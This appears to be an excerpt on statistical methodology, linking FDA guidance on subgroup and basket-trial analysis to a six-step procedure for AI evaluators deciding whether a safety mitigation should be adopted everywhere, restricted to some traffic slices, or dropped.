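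Another draft, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers methods that borrow information between populations within a trial, as hierarchical models do. However, RAPS's *FDA revises master protocol guidance with new section on basket trials* reports that when a company tests one drug in several diseases, the main aim may sometimes be the average effect across all of them.

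Mark Rothmann of the US FDA told Roes and Wittes's panel that if reviewers saw an unexpected difference between men and women, they would first ask whether it had appeared before with the same drug or disease, rather than assume it was real.

### A procedure for AI evaluators

1. Before the test, name the slices and write down in which direction the mitigation should work in each, and why. Find out each slice's share of real traffic and whether the system can recognise the slice before the mitigation acts. Decide whether the main concern is average harm, attackers who can choose their slice, or both.

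2. Fix the smallest gain worth having and the largest loss that would be tolerable in any slice. These margins determine the size of the test. With a violation rate of 20%, an evaluator needs about 800 requests per arm in a slice to have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 5 pp when the true effect is zero. For a margin of 2 pp, the figure is about 5,000.

3. Test whether the effect differs between slices, using all the slices at once. Correct the claims of benefit for the number of comparisons, and list signs of harm without correction. A non-significant interaction does not end the matter if the intervals still include intolerable losses.

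4. Look for artefacts before explaining any difference. Have people label a sample of answers from every slice in both arms, check for slices with no room to improve, count unreadable answers, and run the whole test twice without the mitigation.

5. Write down exactly where the mitigation will run, then test that rule on fresh requests against no mitigation, including any detector it relies on. Add extra requests in slices that showed signs of harm. For agents, run whole tasks.

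6. Adopt the mitigation everywhere if it brings a worthwhile gain at real traffic shares and the fresh test rules out intolerable losses in every slice. Restrict it if the gain holds in slices the system can recognise but other slices show harm or remain uncertain. Drop it if no worthwhile gain survives. If the system cannot recognise the slice that benefits, the choice is between everywhere and nowhere, and a company worried about attackers should reject any option that raises the worst slice's violation rate.
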